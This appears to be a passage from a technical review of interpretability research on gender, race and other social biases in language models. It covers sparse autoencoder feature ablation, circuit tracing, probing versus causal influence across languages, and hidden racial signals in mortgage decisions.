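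The bias searches could compare the fixed vector of each unit inside an MLP with the stored word vectors, as Yu and Ananiadou did for their gender neurons. This would give some idea of whether the neurons in Llama's last two layers promote something like "too sensitive" or simply "women". Switching off neurons that promote "women" might lower a bias score by making the model less likely to mention women at all.

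## Biographies and occupations: tracing gender through sparse features

Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it contributes, including information unrelated to gender. If one neuron helps a model represent both "female" and "nursing", zeroing it to remove the first also damages the second. A sparse autoencoder provides a different kind of mediator. It is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for a single concept.

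In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to find out why a classifier confused gender with occupation in people's biographies, and to correct the error.

### Splitting an activation into features

Let x be an activation, such as the residual stream at one token position. The autoencoder splits it into

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, and the f in front of it is how active that feature is on this input. The vector b is the same for every input, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary does not capture. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty on the sum of the activities, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary can hold far more directions than x has entries, and Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many.

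Suppose that activations have only two entries, that b is zero, and that the dictionary includes a "female" direction (0.8, 0.6) and a "nursing" direction (0.6, −0.8). A word in a female nurse's biography has the activation (2.5, −0.6), which the autoencoder rewrites as

(2.5, −0.6) = 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0.6, −0.8) + (0.1, 0.1)

Each feature contributes 1.2 to the first entry, so setting that entry to zero would remove as much information about nursing as about gender. Ablating the female feature instead gives (1.3, −1.5) and leaves the nursing feature intact.

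The error (0.1, 0.1) also stays in place, because without it, inserting the autoencoder would by itself change the model's behaviour. Any gender information in the error therefore survives the ablation. Here the error points partly in the female direction, so a classifier that reads along that direction would still get a signal of 0.14, down from 1.64. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, the error made up between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the part of the model.

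### Male professors and female nurses

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short texts from the web. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes each text as labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender. The dataset's creators inferred gender from pronouns, according to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). Marks and colleagues kept only professors and nurses. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

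They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers, and averaged the residual stream after the second-to-last layer over all tokens. They then trained a linear classifier on this average to tell professors from nurses, without changing the language model. Either occupation or gender was enough to classify the training examples correctly, and the classifier relied heavily on gender. On the test set it named the right occupation 61.9% of the time, while 87.4% of its answers matched the person's gender, meaning "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. With four groups of equal size, these figures imply that it was right for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

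To find the features behind these answers, Marks and colleagues estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss. They used integrated gradients, the same approximation that later studies applied to neurons, and identified 67 features this way. For each one, a researcher looked at the texts where it was most active and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was set to zero. One feature in the attention output of layer 3 was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept a feature that was active on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the occupation and set them to zero, a procedure they call SHIFT.

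| Classifier | Right occupation | Answer matches gender | Right occupation in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier's answers are unrelated to gender, they match it 50% of the time. Ablation alone closed 86% of the gap in occupation accuracy between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data.

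The retrained classifier provides the most convincing result. Marks and colleagues retrained it on the same biased biographies, in which gender perfectly predicted occupation. If gender had remained easy to read from the activations, the classifier could have learned to use it again, but its answers matched gender only 52% of the time. The researchers also did not need biographies of male nurses or female professors to choose the features. When they instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on gender, occupation accuracy was the same 88.5%.

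Neurons did much worse, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced data. They had planned to have a person sort the neurons too, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Human raters gave the most influential features in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the neurons.

However, these "neurons" were entries of output vectors, like those of Vig and colleagues, not units inside an MLP. When Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, circuits built from MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from entries of the MLP's output. Features clearly beat the entries of output vectors on the biographies, but they might not beat MLP units.

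The experiment also shows more about removing gender than about how a model acquires a stereotype. Marks and colleagues created the link between nurses and women by choosing the training biographies. The classifier also averages over every token, so the word "she" can affect its output directly, whereas in "The nurse said that" an attention head must carry gender to another position.

### From a list of features to a path

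A ranking of 67 features doesn't show which of them feed into which. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each connection as well, much as edge attribution patching does for heads and MLPs. Let u be the activity of an earlier feature, d the activity of a later one, and m the outcome. Then:

effect through the connection ≈ (change in u) × ∂d/∂u × ∂m/∂d

Suppose a feature for female names has an activation of 2. Each unit of that activation raises a later "female" feature by 0.5, and each unit of the later feature adds 0.3 to the classifier's score for "nurse". Setting the first feature to zero then lowers the score by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 through this connection.

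Features in the residual streams of successive layers need a correction. The earlier feature can reach the later one directly, because the stream carries it forward, or through the attention and MLP features in between. To avoid counting the indirect routes twice, one subtracts them:

direct rate = ∂d/∂u − sum of (∂d/∂w × ∂w/∂u) over every intermediate w

If the total rate is 0.5, and an MLP feature responds to u at a rate of 0.4 and changes d at a rate of 0.5, the indirect route accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the direct rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Reconstruction errors also count as nodes, so part of a path can run through something nobody can interpret.

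The connections with large enough effects form a graph that runs from the input words to the classifier. Many of its nodes respond to gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to nursing or to science and academia. Since biographies don't follow a fixed template, Marks and colleagues added up each feature's effect over all token positions. The graph therefore shows which layers a path passes through, but not which words.

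Their grammar experiments show movement between words more clearly. In "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect that "athlete" is singular. Attention then moves this information to the end of the clause, where later features make a singular verb more likely. Across four sentence types, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference. But the 86-node circuit that the researchers fully annotated for sentences like this one accounted for only 21%.

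More recent studies often replace the autoencoder with a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that, with the transcoder in place, holding the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps at their values for a given prompt makes the rest of the computation linear. One feature's effect on another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. These effects can be drawn as a graph, in which *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95%. Because the attention weights are frozen, such a graph can show what a head copied from "nurse", but not why the head attended to that word.

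A graph averaged over thousands of texts may also fit few of them individually. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, on tasks such as addition and science questions. The MLP neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up only about 4% of any one circuit. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were much more consistent but hardly specific to the task. With one of the two search methods, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. They report preliminary evidence that circuits of sparse features don't solve either problem. They didn't study bias, but their results are a reason to check the biography graph on individual biographies.

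### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced the gradient calculations with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activities of the features on many texts and looks for a small set that predicts the occupation:

minimise: prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

The penalty λ pushes most coefficients to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest coefficients and ablates those related to gender, as in SHIFT. Yin and colleagues repeated the professor and nurse experiment on Pythia-70M and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The times below exclude retraining and the hours a person spends inspecting features.

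| Model and method | Features | Seconds | Right occupation after ablation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT | 49 | 257.6 | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso | 41 | 36.5 | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SHIFT | 65 | 371.2 | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CircuitLasso | 55 | 47.2 | 77.5% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SHIFT | 71 | 908.4 | 77.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso | 59 | 107.4 | 81.5% | 96.9% |

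CircuitLasso used about a sixth fewer features, ran seven to eight times as fast, and had slightly higher accuracy. After retraining, accuracy in the worst group was about the same for both methods, for example 88.7% against 89.0% on Pythia-70M.

But for this task CircuitLasso looks at the features of only one layer, and Yin and colleagues say that the test does not involve a multilayer circuit. SHIFT was designed to trace features through many parts of the model. Such tracing may be unnecessary here, since Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, got good results on the same kind of task with one autoencoder of a newer type. Some of CircuitLasso's saving may therefore come from skipping the other layers.

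CircuitLasso also feeds the remaining features directly into the classifier, without turning them back into an activation. This leaves out the reconstruction error, so gender information can't leak through it. It also means the experiment never intervenes on the language model.

Simpler methods did well too. One baseline gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma 2 2B it reached 90.1%, far above either method before retraining.

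The gender figures are harder to compare. For Pythia-70M, Yin and colleagues list 50.1% for CircuitLasso, closer to the ideal than SHIFT's 54.0%. If 50.1% were the share of answers matching gender, as the figure is for SHIFT, then with an overall accuracy of 90.5%, the worst group's accuracy would be at least 81%. They list 75.8% for that group, so they may have measured gender differently.

The method can also produce paths by using the features of one layer to predict those of the next. Yin and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, using sentences from linguistics papers, and found features for words ending in "-self" in each layer from 8 to 12. They also found a link from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, which they call spurious. They suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry".

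The same thing could easily happen with gender. If "she" and "nurse" appear together in every biography, a regression may link their features even when neither affects the other. A researcher would have to ablate the first feature and see whether the second changes.

### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

Removing all information about gender from a model would stop it from stereotyping nurses, but would also leave it unable to tell that "Lakshmi" is usually a woman's name. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether a model can lose the stereotype and still recognize the gender of names. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or occupations and asked it to label each item with a gender or a race. For occupations, they also asked for a level of education.

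Accuracy on 400 names measured recognition. For the 41 occupations, they measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution:

KL = Σ P(c) × log( P(c) / R(c) )

Here P(c) is the share of answers in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. The reference was an even split for gender and race, and US labour statistics for education. A score of 0 means the answers match the reference exactly.

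They chose the features to ablate in two main ways. Attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer. Correlation ranks them by how closely their activity tracks a demographic label, whether or not they affect the answer. With each method, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero.

| Features chosen on | Method | Name accuracy | Bias on occupations |
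|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 |
| Race of names | correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 |
| Race of occupations | correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | 0.910 → 1.011 |
| Gender of names | attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 |
| Gender of names | correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | 0.686 → 0.656 |
| Education for occupations | attribution | – | 1.692 → 2.969 |
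| Education for occupations | correlation | – | 1.692 → 1.172 |

The bias column refers to race, gender or education, depending on the row. The first row is the clearest success, as racial bias fell by a third and accuracy fell by two percentage points. Ablating features that merely track race made the bias worse, and in one case also damaged recognition.

The ablation reduced gender stereotyping for only a few occupations. Shan and Mueller report that the scores for "cook", "CEO" and "supervisor" fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, while most occupations didn't change at all. Averaged over 41 occupations, those three account for 0.041 of the total fall of 0.042.

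Removal backfired most clearly for education. After attribution features were removed, the model almost always answered "Bachelor". Its answers for teachers went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor, and its answers for counselors went from 75% Master to 86% Bachelor. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, because the model seems to fall back on the most common answer. Removing correlation features instead gave a better average score but made some answers worse. For lawyers, the share of "Doctoral" answers fell from 100% to 43%, although American lawyers normally hold a Juris Doctor.

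The results also depended on whether the model wrote the label after the item, as in the experiments above, or before it. When the label came first, every race ablation increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. When Shan and Mueller ablated only the race features that both methods had selected on names, bias in the original format nearly doubled, from 0.910 to 1.784. The same feature can evidently contribute to bias in one prompt and reduce it in another.

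It is unclear what the attribution features represent. Those that Shan and Mueller describe are active on dates, numbers, program code and technical terms. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with certain groups. But the prompts require rigid lists with dashes and line breaks, so features for code and numbers might just help the model produce such lists. Attribution ablations raised the perplexity of the answers by 30% on average, which fits this simpler explanation. A control with random features would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

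They also tested the gender features on the pronoun sentences of Winogender. On the 240 sentences that go against a stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with attribution features. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to lists. But accuracy rose almost as much, to 78.6%, with correlation features, which had slightly increased gender bias on the occupation lists. The choice of features mattered much less here, so the gain may not come from removing a specific stereotype.

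### Labels, missing concepts and the error term

SHIFT depends on a person recognising which features concern gender. This is easy when a feature is active on "she" but harder when it is active on a mixture of words. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared its judgments with labels they assigned by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation, even after the researchers refined the instructions. The model often missed features related to a concept.

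*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, avoids the problem by choosing features with a probe trained on gender labels. This takes fewer resources and is more consistent, but it requires knowing in advance which bias to look for. SHIFT was attractive partly because a person could notice an unwanted cue without labels for it.

Models also rarely represent gender with a single feature. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that removing more of the top gender features generally made the occupation classifier more accurate, so removing only the most obvious one leaves others active. In some tests on Gemma 2 2B, however, removing features made the classifier worse.

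A dictionary can also lack the relevant concept. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. On activations from real models, dictionaries with partly random features scored similarly to fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing). A feature with a clear label and a measurable effect may therefore not be a unit that the model uses.

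Failing to find a feature is equally weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the concept. Shan and Mueller couldn't run their ablations on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. A study of mortgage decisions found no usable race features. In both cases, the information could be spread over many features or be part of the reconstruction error.

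The error term can matter a lot even when small. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their grammar circuits, the model's performance dropped sharply, so those errors carried information necessary for the task. In the biography experiment, the retrained classifier found little usable gender information in what remained after ablation, including the errors. But it was a linear classifier working on an average over tokens, and a more flexible one might have recovered more. A stricter test would be to train a second classifier on the balanced biographies to predict gender directly from the ablated activations.

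## Stereotypes in four languages: where they can be read and where they change the answer

A classifier, or probe, that recovers gender from a model's activations shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. In September 2026, researchers measured both the presence and the use of the same stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes detected the stereotypes best in the middle layers, while the estimated influence on the answer was greatest at the last layer.

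The questions came from MBBQ, a multilingual version of BBQ, which asks about two people from different groups. One asks whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, yet the answer changed between English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The answers alone don't show whether a model represents the stereotype about older people more weakly in one language, or represents it equally well in all four but relies on it less in some.

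### What the probes found

A linear probe multiplies the entries of an activation h by learned weights w and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The probe computes one such score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. The team trained probes at every layer, for each language and for six categories: age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

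They measured success with macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If 90% of the examples have the same label, a probe that always predicts that label has 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.47. In Llama, macro-F1 peaked at 0.845 in layer 15, with layers numbered 0 to 31.

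A probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in its training data. As a control, the team trained probes on shuffled labels, which have no connection to the text. The real probes scored clearly higher than these from about layer 8. Stronger limits on the size of the weights lowered the scores by 0.04 to 0.07 but didn't change which layer scored highest. For sexual orientation, however, several combinations of language and model stayed close to the control. OLMo-7B, a fourth model, also stayed close to it in every language except English.

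These controls make it unlikely that the probes were fitting noise, but they can't show what the probes detected. Shuffling the labels also breaks their connection to telltale words, so a probe that detects only such words would still pass. D'Souza's classifier for GPT-2 did as well on the starting vectors as on later activations, probably because it detected such words. Whether the rise after layer 8 rules out such a probe depends on the position, because at the last position even a simple cue can be detected only after attention has moved it there.

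### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what a model uses, one sparse feature at a time. They told the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones. If f is a feature's activity and v its direction, the probe's reading is approximately a sum over features:

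w · h ≈ f₁(w · v₁) + f₂(w · v₂) + …

A feature is relevant for the probe if v lines up with w, and for the model if changing f changes the gap between the scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 of the 100 features that ranked highest for the probe were also in the top 100 for the model, although chance would give fewer than one.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated equal numbers of features from different groups. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists reversed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features reversed 27%. The difference was smaller on statements the team had not used for the rankings, with 12.2% reversed for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. A probe can therefore help find features that affect the answer, but many of those it weights most heavily have little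 effect.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count easily, but the vectors no longer influenced the answer, apparently because attention had stopped collecting information from those positions.

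### Why influence peaks at the last layer

For the stereotypes, the team estimated influence with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of a patch. In Llama, the estimated influence peaked 16 layers after the probe score did, a gap of half the model's depth. Across the three models, the gap ranged from 36% to 53% of the depth.

As in the "nurse" example, patching the residual stream after the last layer always produces the total effect at the answering position and none at earlier words such as "grandfather". Influence can therefore peak at the last layer even if a model settles on its answer early, so a peak there doesn't establish that the models form a stereotype halfway through and apply it much later.

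Consider two imaginary models with 32 layers, in which the counterfactual prompt shifts the answer by 4 logits. In the first, attention carries the information from the person's position to the answering position in layers 10 to 12. In the second, it does so in layers 28 to 30. Exact patches of the residual stream would give these effects:

| Patch after layer | Early transfer, person | Early transfer, answer | Late transfer, person | Late transfer, answer |
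|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 31 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

At the answering position, the effect in both models is largest after layer 31. In the first model, it is that large from layer 12 onward, but a small error in the estimates is enough to put the highest value at the end. The two models differ in where the effect rises. A real delay would make the effect rise late at the answering position and fall late at the words about the person.

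Nanda shows such a grid of layers and positions for GPT-2 Small, using the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The counterfactual changes the second "John" to "Mary". The effect stays at that name through the early layers, moves to the last word in layers 7 and 8, and remains there. Nanda notes that where the effect starts and ends was obvious in advance. The informative part was that it moved abruptly, without stopping at the words in between.

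A test like this needs real patches because Nanda found that gradient estimates are poor for the residual stream as a whole. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was caused by LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before it enters each part of the model. They retrained GPT-2 Small to work without LayerNorm, and the estimates didn't improve.

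The errors can be large even for heads. On the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang found an average error of 20% to 53% of the range of the true effects in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the task, and 61% in Gemma-2-9B. Since most of the error comes from the layers after the patch, the estimates should be most reliable near the output, where few layers remain. The curve for the stereotypes may therefore be least reliable in the middle layers, where the probes peaked.

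The probe peak may not be specific to stereotypes either. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers commonly expect information to be most readable in the middle layers, because these lie between those that process the input and those that prepare the output. If most properties are easiest to read halfway through, and influence at the answering position is always greatest at the end, almost any property will show a gap of about half the model's depth between its two peaks. Running the same two measurements on something neutral, such as which of the two people the text mentions first, would show whether stereotypes are unusual. Both measurements would also have to use the same position.

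### Removing features one at a time

The team also ablated individual sparse features whose activity differed between contrasting texts for a social category. Of the 139 Llama features with available descriptions, 123 matched the category they were chosen for, including features for childhood, autism and gendered pronouns.

The researchers measured the effects with SHADES, a collection of stereotypes in 16 languages. It doesn't include Turkish, so this test covered the other three languages. The features came from four existing sets of autoencoders, two of them for the same Llama model. Negative changes mean less measured bias.

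| Autoencoders | Features tested | Similar effect across languages | Average change in bias | Cases where bias fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 535 | 18% | −0.055 | 62.5% |
| Gemma, English | 744 | 6% | −0.016 | 58.1% |
| Qwen, multilingual | 702 | 6% | −0.001 | 50.6% |
| Llama, multilingual | 499 | 7% | +0.0002 | 43.4% |

Removing a feature could thus increase bias as well as reduce it. For disability, ablation with the English autoencoders moved Llama towards the stereotype by 0.280 on average and moved Gemma away from it by 0.090. A feature that is active on text about disabled people may support a stereotype or carry information that counts against one, and its activity alone isn't enough to tell which.

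The two Llama rows are harder to dismiss, because they use the same model and differ only in their autoencoders. The English set allows 50 active features at a time. If another set spreads the same information over more features, removing one feature will have less effect. The sets also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

After removing a feature, the team put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model without the reconstruction error, which Marks and colleagues kept in place. If the baseline was the untouched model, part of the measured change comes from losing the error rather than the feature. That part would be the same for every feature in a layer and might account for some of the average reduction in Llama.

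The ablations also fit poorly with the idea that stereotypes have their greatest influence in the final layers. A feature's layer barely predicted whether removing it would raise or lower bias. Removing later features tended to have slightly smaller effects, even though attribution peaked late. Attribution and ablation can disagree because removing an early feature can affect everything that later layers compute from it.

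### Transfer across languages and categories

To decide whether a feature had similar effects across languages, the team compared the spread of its effects with their average size:

language score = standard deviation of the effects / average absolute effect

A feature counted as language-agnostic if its score was below 0.5. Suppose that removing a feature changes bias by −0.10, −0.08 and −0.12 in three languages. Dividing the standard deviation, 0.016, by the average size of the change, 0.10, gives a score of 0.16, so the feature passes. With changes of −0.10, −0.02 and −0.03, the score is 0.71 and the feature fails, even though bias fell in every language. The test requires changes of similar size, so features that fail it may still change bias in the same direction in every language.

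Features can also pass by luck. Suppose the three effects are independent random numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero. One can picture them as a direction in three-dimensional space. The score is below 0.5 if this direction lies within 26.6° of the line where all three effects are equal, and the share of random directions that do is

1 − cos 26.6° ≈ 10.6%

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the standard deviation lowers this to 7.4%. Three of the four sets of autoencoders had rates of 6% or 7%, no higher than such random effects would produce. Only the English autoencoders for Llama, at 18%, provide clear evidence of features that transfer between languages. These features also had larger average effects than the rest, but this wasn't the case in the other sets.

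No feature passed the corresponding test across social categories. This is partly because the test is harder to pass with more values to compare. With six categories, random effects would pass less than 1% of the time. The way features were selected also matters, because a feature chosen for age that lowers age bias by 0.3 and leaves the five other categories unchanged would score 2.2, far above the threshold. The result suggests that removing a single feature won't reduce all kinds of bias, but it doesn't show that the categories have separate mechanisms. Gamboa and colleagues found considerable overlap between the top neurons for different biases, and two biases can share a neuron even if removing it affects them differently.

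### A study with no gap

In a study from August 2026, the layers where stereotypes could be read seemed to be the same layers where they changed the answer. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to wording that women use more often, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The study used 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each request, one with wording associated with women and one with wording associated with men.

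Across four models, the women-associated version of a prompt generally led to simpler text, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4, the model tested for style, also gave less formal responses to it. Adding a typically male or female name for the sign-off had no significant effect. Some of the difference could be a response to awkward prompts, because raters found the women-associated versions less realistic, at 3.35 out of 5 compared with 4.33.

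Van Koevering and Field looked inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. A probe for the type of wording was at chance on the starting vectors, reached 96.2% accuracy after one layer and peaked at 98.8% in layer 5. Patching had the largest effects in layers 0 to 7. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the results of both methods point to the early layers.

However, the probe's accuracy hardly has a peak. It stays above 96% through the last layer, so the wording is about as readable there as in layer 5. The chance-level accuracy at the start is also odd. Van Koevering and Field say they averaged the vectors over all positions, and an average of starting vectors still reflects which words are in the prompt, so a probe should be able to use words like "maybe" straight away. One possible explanation is that the activations came from a single position near the end, where every prompt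 has the same token.

For the patches, they copied a layer's activations from the men-associated prompt into the run on the women-associated one. They then compared the probabilities of the next word with and without the patch, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(word) × ln( P(word) / Q(word) )

The average was 6.57 for layer 0, 5.89 for layer 15 and 5.44 for layer 22. If the patch covered every position, it amounted to swapping the prompt, and the result should be the same at every layer. The average fell by 17% between layers 0 and 22, a drop of 1.13, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 3.5 across prompts in the top layers.

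An exact swap is difficult here because the prompts differ in length. One request for a visa cover letter has 16 words in the men-associated version and 41 in the other. Van Koevering and Field don't say which positions they patched or how they matched them. If they paired positions by number, many words would have received the vectors of unrelated words, which could disrupt the model regardless of how the prompts were worded.

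A divergence of 6.5 is large enough to make this a real concern. It means that a word is typically about 665 times as likely under one set of probabilities as under the other, which is a lot for two requests for the same letter. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the shared features reversed many answers with an average divergence of only 0.11, although the models and tasks differ. We would also need the divergence between ordinary runs on the two prompts, which is missing. If it is also about 6.5, the early patches mostly reproduced a swap of the prompt, but if it is much smaller, they probably damaged the model.

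The choice of positions could therefore explain why only one study found a gap. Patching at the answering position tends to produce larger effects in late layers, while patching at the words of the prompt tends to produce larger effects in early ones. Neither pattern alone shows where a model turns a social cue into a different answer.

Van Koevering and Field also tried steering, which gives more direct evidence about the information their probe found. They added the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to the activations at layer 5. A moderate push in the women-associated direction made the output more hesitant, with phrases such as "I'm not sure if". The same push in the opposite direction produced broken formatting and stray place names, and doubling the push either way reduced the text to repeated fragments. So the direction can affect how much the model hedges, but the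 experiment didn't test whether it also makes the model write simpler letters.

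## Mortgage applications: equal decisions with a racial signal inside the model

The models in the earlier sections gave different answers for different social groups, but a model can also give two groups the same answers while its internal states differ between them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) describe such a case in mortgage lending in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They conclude that a racial signal inside the model could still change decisions, so an audit that only checks outputs can miss a bias. Their main evidence comes from steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs.

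### Equal approval rates

Tripathy and Buckmann gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer open model that Google trained to follow instructions. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. Only the applicant's name differed, with one of 15 names associated with Black Americans in one version and one of 15 associated with White Americans in the other. The model could answer only "A" to approve or "B" to deny, so its decision depends on the sign of

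margin = logit("A") − logit("B")

The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Changing the name changed the decision in only 22 pairs. The model approved only the White-associated version in 12 of them and only the Black-associated version in 10, about what chance would produce (p = 0.83). The 95% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates is roughly −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so a large gap is unlikely. The margins were also similar at every level of credit score. Approval rates rose with credit score, which shows that the model used the information in the applications.

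In mediation analysis terms, the total effect of the name is close to zero, but that may depend on how the prompt indicates race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real American mortgage applications and changed the neighborhood from mostly White to mostly minority. Three of the four models it tested denied the minority versions more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications for Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of the same applications for White ones. Tripathy and Buckmann found no bias in the instruction-tuned version of that model when only the names differed.

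### A difference that grows with depth

To look inside Gemma, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the residual stream at the last position, where the model produces its answer. For each layer l, they averaged the difference between the two versions over all pairs:

μ(l) = average of [ h(l, Black-associated name) − h(l, White-associated name) ]

The length of this vector rose from near 0 at the start to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 after the last. The paper interprets the rise as the model amplifying a racial signal, and the fall as a final safeguard that keeps the signal out of the decision.

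Neither interpretation is necessary. The difference has to start at zero, as in the "nurse" example, because both prompts end in the same token. Its later growth is hard to separate from the growth of the residual stream as a whole. Tripathy and Buckmann report that the difference is about 1% of the size of an individual state at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew about as fast as the states themselves.

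Such growth is common. In a 46-layer Gemma model, the average length of the residual stream rose from about 940 to 42,900, according to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured smaller increases over the layers it analysed, by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. One possible explanation, from *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), is that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a length of about √L. To have much influence on this sum, a later layer must add a vector of similar length, so the additions grow as well.

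The fall from 1,200 to 8 probably reflects a rescaling step. Before a Gemma 3 model scores the possible next words, it normalises the final vector. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives the formula, which, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

normalised entry = entry / √(average of the squared entries) × (1 + learned scale)

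Tripathy and Buckmann ran the model with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that this library records the last hidden state of Llama and Qwen2 models after the final normalisation. If it does the same for Gemma 3, the value of 8 is on a different scale from the values before it.

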